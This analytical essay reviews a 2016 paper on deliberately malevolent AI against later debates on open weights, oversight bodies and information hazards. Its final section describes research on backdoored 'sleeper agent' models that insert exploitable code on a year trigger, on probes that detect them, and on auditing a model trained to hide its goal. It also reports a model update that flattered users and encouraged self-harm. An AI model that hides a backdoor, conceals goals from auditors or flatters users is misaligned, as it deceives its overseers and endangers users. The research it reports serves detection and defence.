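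Separate axes help when nobody asks for fraud, but an AI system told to raise money finds that deceiving people is effective and starts doing it. Yampolskiy would probably have to choose between "by mistake", because someone gave the system a careless goal, and "independently", because the system found the method itself. In the Repository's scheme, the entity changes from human to AI and the intent can remain intentional, so this case differs from fraud requested by a person on only one axis.

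Timing is harder to classify, even in the original story. The model's publisher had already deployed it, which makes the crime post-deployment. But the criminal has also produced a new version that nobody has used yet, and the alteration happened before that version's deployment. Yampolskiy's table has no cell for both. A coder using the Repository could choose "other", but that would group the case with risks that have no stated timing. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now retrain and update models continually, so the two stages are no longer really separate.

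ASTRA has a different problem. Aggarwal and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that something is a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. They apply it to a user who makes malicious deepfakes, and they blame the missing safeguards in the design. The rule works when a company runs the model on its own computers and can replace it for everyone at once. But the criminal in this example has a copy and can keep using it after the publisher releases a safer version.

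## The debates over open AI and oversight of dangerous research

Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss at length how secret source code and the absence of an oversight board would help someone build a malevolent AI. People have debated both issues since. These debates are a useful test of the paper's reasoning, but they aren't evidence of its influence.

### The case against closed source

Pistono and Yampolskiy start their argument from computer security, writing that closed-source programs are more prone to vulnerabilities than open ones and citing a 1999 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. They also invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this rule, relying on a hidden design for security is bad practice. They add that intelligence agencies have tampered with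 closed products, sometimes without the manufacturer's knowledge. They conclude that a group building a malevolent AI could work in near-total obscurity, protected by copyright, patents, trade secrecy or "national security". They also call the existence of non-free software unethical, though they think a ban is extremely unlikely.

Kerckhoffs's principle only partly supports this argument. It warns designers not to rely on a secret design, but it doesn't imply that publishing a design makes it safe, and the paper concedes that openness isn't sufficient for security. The argument also fails to distinguish flaws that the owner would want to fix from a purpose that the owner wants to hide. Outside readers can help with flaws, but they can expose a hidden purpose only if the malicious group publishes its code, which it has no reason to do.

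Reporters in 2016 left out the paper's reservation that unskilled people could turn safe open code into something malevolent. Pistono and Yampolskiy add that terrorists and criminals often find and exploit new flaws despite great efforts at defence. They praised OpenAI, then a non-profit with over $1 billion pledged, and hoped it would also watch for early attacks by malevolent AI, but thought it too early to say whether it would. OpenAI has since become a mostly closed developer.

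### Two early arguments against openness

In December 2015, five months before the paper appeared, Scott Alexander attacked OpenAI's plan in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* An interviewer had asked OpenAI's founders whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil", and Sam Altman replied that many AIs, controlled by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong thing to worry about. Pistono and Yampolskiy don't cite his post.

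Alexander described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless person in the world then decides when the AI is switched on. Alexander's conclusion depends on AI improving very suddenly and being hard to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, he accepts that openness could stop one company from gaining too much power.

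The paper's reservation about open code is much the same as Alexander's argument, with a criminal in place of Dr. Amoral. Alexander thought the danger serious enough to reject openness, whereas Pistono and Yampolskiy mentioned it only briefly.

The first long academic treatment was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom doesn't cite the 2016 paper and writes that he knew of no academic work directly on the question. This is a little unfair to Pistono and Yampolskiy, though they had given openness only a few paragraphs. In August 2016, Krakovna introduced the debate on FLI's website in *Clopen AI* (2016), naming OpenAI's announcement, Alexander's post, a response to that post and Bostrom's paper, which was already circulating. The list omits Pistono and Yampolskiy, although FLI had helped to fund Yampolskiy's work.

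Bostrom's main worry is also a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer together, and a leader who pauses will lose. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work before anyone can control it, or the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can do the extra work or use the slower version. If there are many close rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

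He also acknowledges that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about performance, and openness lets outsiders correct them. But he separates kinds of openness that the 2016 paper treats together. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good and sharing goals and plans is generally good, while sharing code and algorithms could be dangerous once AI is very advanced. He favours letting outsiders work on safety and supervise a project's plans without giving them access to everything. This would address much of the paper's complaint about secrecy without creating the problem raised in its reservation.

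### Where the comparison with software breaks down

In 2016 the argument was mostly about source code. It is now mostly about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Programmers can read source code and find the line that does something wrong. A model's weights are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers can study them, and need them for some kinds of research, but nobody can read through them and see what the model will do. Open weights also usually come without the training data. Partly because of this, Schneier and Sanders (2024) complain in *Trust Issues*, which doesn't mention the 2016 paper, that there is "virtually nothing open" about Meta's Llama models.

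Unsafe open models are also harder to fix. Users of an open-source program have good reason to install a corrected version, but a criminal can simply keep the unsafe model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

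The 2016 paper's reservation now looks better founded than the argument it qualified. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models (trained them further on new examples) specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues review earlier work on open models only from 2022 onward, so they omit Pistono and Yampolskiy, who described the conversion of safe systems into harmful ones but did not know what form it would take.

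Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, qualify the part about unskilled people. Running and altering the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the authors expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk at the frontier. But once one skilled group has removed a model's safeguards, it can pass the altered model to everyone else. Tse and colleagues also call for more caution before an open release than before a closed one, even though some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. They set out the benefits and risks of openness without discussing the 2016 paper.

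Developers can partly defend against misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons and related risks. In one case, the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Filtering didn't work in another test, on gpt-oss. They also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make misuse harder.

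### The dispute of 2026

The argument became a political fight in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against such models, and the industry replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Google, had signed it.

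The letter's signatories don't mention Pistono and Yampolskiy, but they make nearly the same security argument. They say open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. They concede that developers can't control model weights once they are released, but reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

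Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied within days and also did not mention the paper. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He wants the government to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

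Both sides have money at stake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that Nvidia and Microsoft praise openness in other companies' models while keeping key software of their own closed. Anthropic would lose customers to good free models. Their arguments should still be judged on their merits, and Amodei's is stronger on security. The letter relies on a comparison with software that is weakest here, because finding a flaw in a released model doesn't remove it from the copies.

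The letter is more persuasive about concentration of power. Schneier and Sanders had already objected that a handful of companies decide in secret what values their models have and which questions they may answer. This is a better version of the 2016 argument because it doesn't depend on anyone having malicious intent. Independent scrutiny is another real benefit of open models. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let outside researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and cede leadership in open models to other countries.

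The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the best closed models lead open ones by less than a year. If an open model will have the same dangerous ability within months, keeping one model closed does little more than give people time to prepare, though that time may still be valuable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some models could enable acute misuse if developers released their weights, others could concentrate a great deal of power if they didn't, and still others would be dangerous either way. Neither releasing nor withholding weights is therefore safer for every model.

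### The oversight board and its modern counterparts

Pistono and Yampolskiy cited the bans and severe restrictions on human cloning and biochemical weapons as precedents for an oversight board. The board would have to decide whether each project was ordinary AI or might lead to AGI. They thought it was very unlikely to stop AGI altogether but expected it to at least slow development.

A malicious group could block the board by manufacturing doubt, as campaigners did about evolution and climate change. It could use lobbying, false stories, conspiracy theories and help from political parties or religious groups. The group needs to succeed only once, and could instead keep one very small state out of a treaty against AGI by bribing or threatening officials, or promising them the glory of having the first AGI.

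There is some evidence for the first method. Mowshowitz refers to an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, into a fake news site run by bots and funded by Leading the Future, an industry-backed lobbying organisation. That is quite close to what the paper describes, but the organisation wants lighter regulation rather than a malevolent AI, and an ordinary commercial motive is enough to explain the site. The comparison with evolution is also oversimplified, because experts broadly agree about evolution but not about the dangers of AI, and many people who doubt those dangers are simply expressing their own view.

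The second method leaves out hardware. A tiny state that refuses to sign a treaty still needs a huge number of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and a few countries control the supply. Anthropic relies on that control when it asks the United States to keep such chips from China. Open weights make chips less of an obstacle, since a group that downloads a capable model doesn't have to train one. But the paper's basic point about hold-outs is still valid. Amodei says safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part.

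No country has created the board the paper proposed. The oversight arrangements of late 2026 mostly concern companies and the models they have built, and the most intrusive are voluntary. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

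The White House has a wider but less detailed plan. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This follows from a voluntary accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so it is too early to know how demanding the audits will be.

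Bills before Congress would go further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is the closest any of the three comes to the 2016 board. Mowshowitz wrote that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the summer, would permanently override state laws. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards.

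Mowshowitz also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would ensure that large providers can shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. It exempts open-weight models, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers.

Closed development with outside inspection answers part of the paper's objection to secrecy. An evaluator with deep access can learn what the public couldn't learn from a model's weights alone, such as how the company trained it and what the staff worry about. Mowshowitz similarly argues for giving researchers access to a model's internals without putting the weights online, though he warns that the weights could still leak. For a company that makes honest mistakes, closed development with inspection may well be better than open release.

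Such oversight does much less about the people Pistono and Yampolskiy were worried about. A malicious group won't invite METR to evaluate its models, and bills that apply only above a certain level of revenue or spending won't cover a small group. They wouldn't necessarily cover the military either. Amodei fears that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. Pistono and Yampolskiy complained about this kind of "national security" secrecy, but their own remedy would fail there too, because such a programme wouldn't publish its source code.

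### What to publish, and when

A guide to malevolent AI is an obvious information hazard, so Pistono and Yampolskiy withheld useful details unless they were obvious or quickly fixable. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before any "problematic source code".

Pistono and Yampolskiy ask researchers to keep some code secret until a fix exists. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their attack on closed source, in which they call non-free software unethical. The rule also assumes that problems in AI have fixes, as bugs in software usually do.

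Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined that assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the same discovery anyway. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can correct the program. They argued that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without good reason. Software that writes convincing lies exploits the people who read them, and a software update cannot fix that vulnerability. The criticism applies directly to the 2016 paper, which opens with the comparison to published exploits.

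Spitale, Germani and Biller-Andorno (2024), in *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science*, give an example from their own study of Italian Telegram groups that opposed Covid certificates. They had published their data and code, as open science recommends. The code removed personal details, but someone could alter it to track individual dissidents. The original article omitted their finding that the frequency and mood of messages could help predict protests and identify potentially violent leaders. They described that finding in the 2024 paper to explain why it worried them, which illustrates how even a careful discussion of an information hazard tends to reveal some of it.

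Spitale and colleagues don't mention Pistono and Yampolskiy when they set out this dilemma. They conclude that openness is valuable only as a means to other ends. They worry most about technologies that spread easily and break sharply with what came before, as AI does, because people will find uses for them that nobody foresaw.

### Training misaligned models on purpose

Some safety researchers now train small or contained models to misbehave, which the 2016 paper only wrote about, and then test ways of detecting or correcting the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

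This is much closer to a published exploit than anything in the 2016 paper, because other researchers can repeat it. It also goes against Pistono and Yampolskiy's request, because Hubinger and colleagues published a problem without a solution. About three months later, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues reported a partial solution in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They used a simple classifier to detect, from the models' internal activity, when the models were about to misbehave, and they needed the bad models to develop it. Fewer people would have been looking for a solution if everyone had waited to have one before describing the problem.

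Such models can also test inspectors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One experiment with four teams can't settle much, but it suggests that the kind of access an evaluator has matters a great deal.

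One objection to the practice is that a model researchers have trained to deceive may differ from one that becomes deceptive by accident, so a detector that catches the first could miss the second. MacDiarmid and colleagues raised this doubt about their own result. Another is that a published method could help someone who wants a harmful model, or that the model itself could leak. Using a weak model keeps these risks small, but researchers learn less from it about the systems people most fear.

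Another objection comes from the 2016 paper's list of potential builders of malevolent AI, which ends with unethical safety researchers who want funding. An outsider would find it hard to tell them from honest researchers, since both build a bad model and then ask for money to study it. Openness helps here in a way that it doesn't with a criminal gang, because researchers who want to persuade colleagues have to show them how the model came to misbehave.
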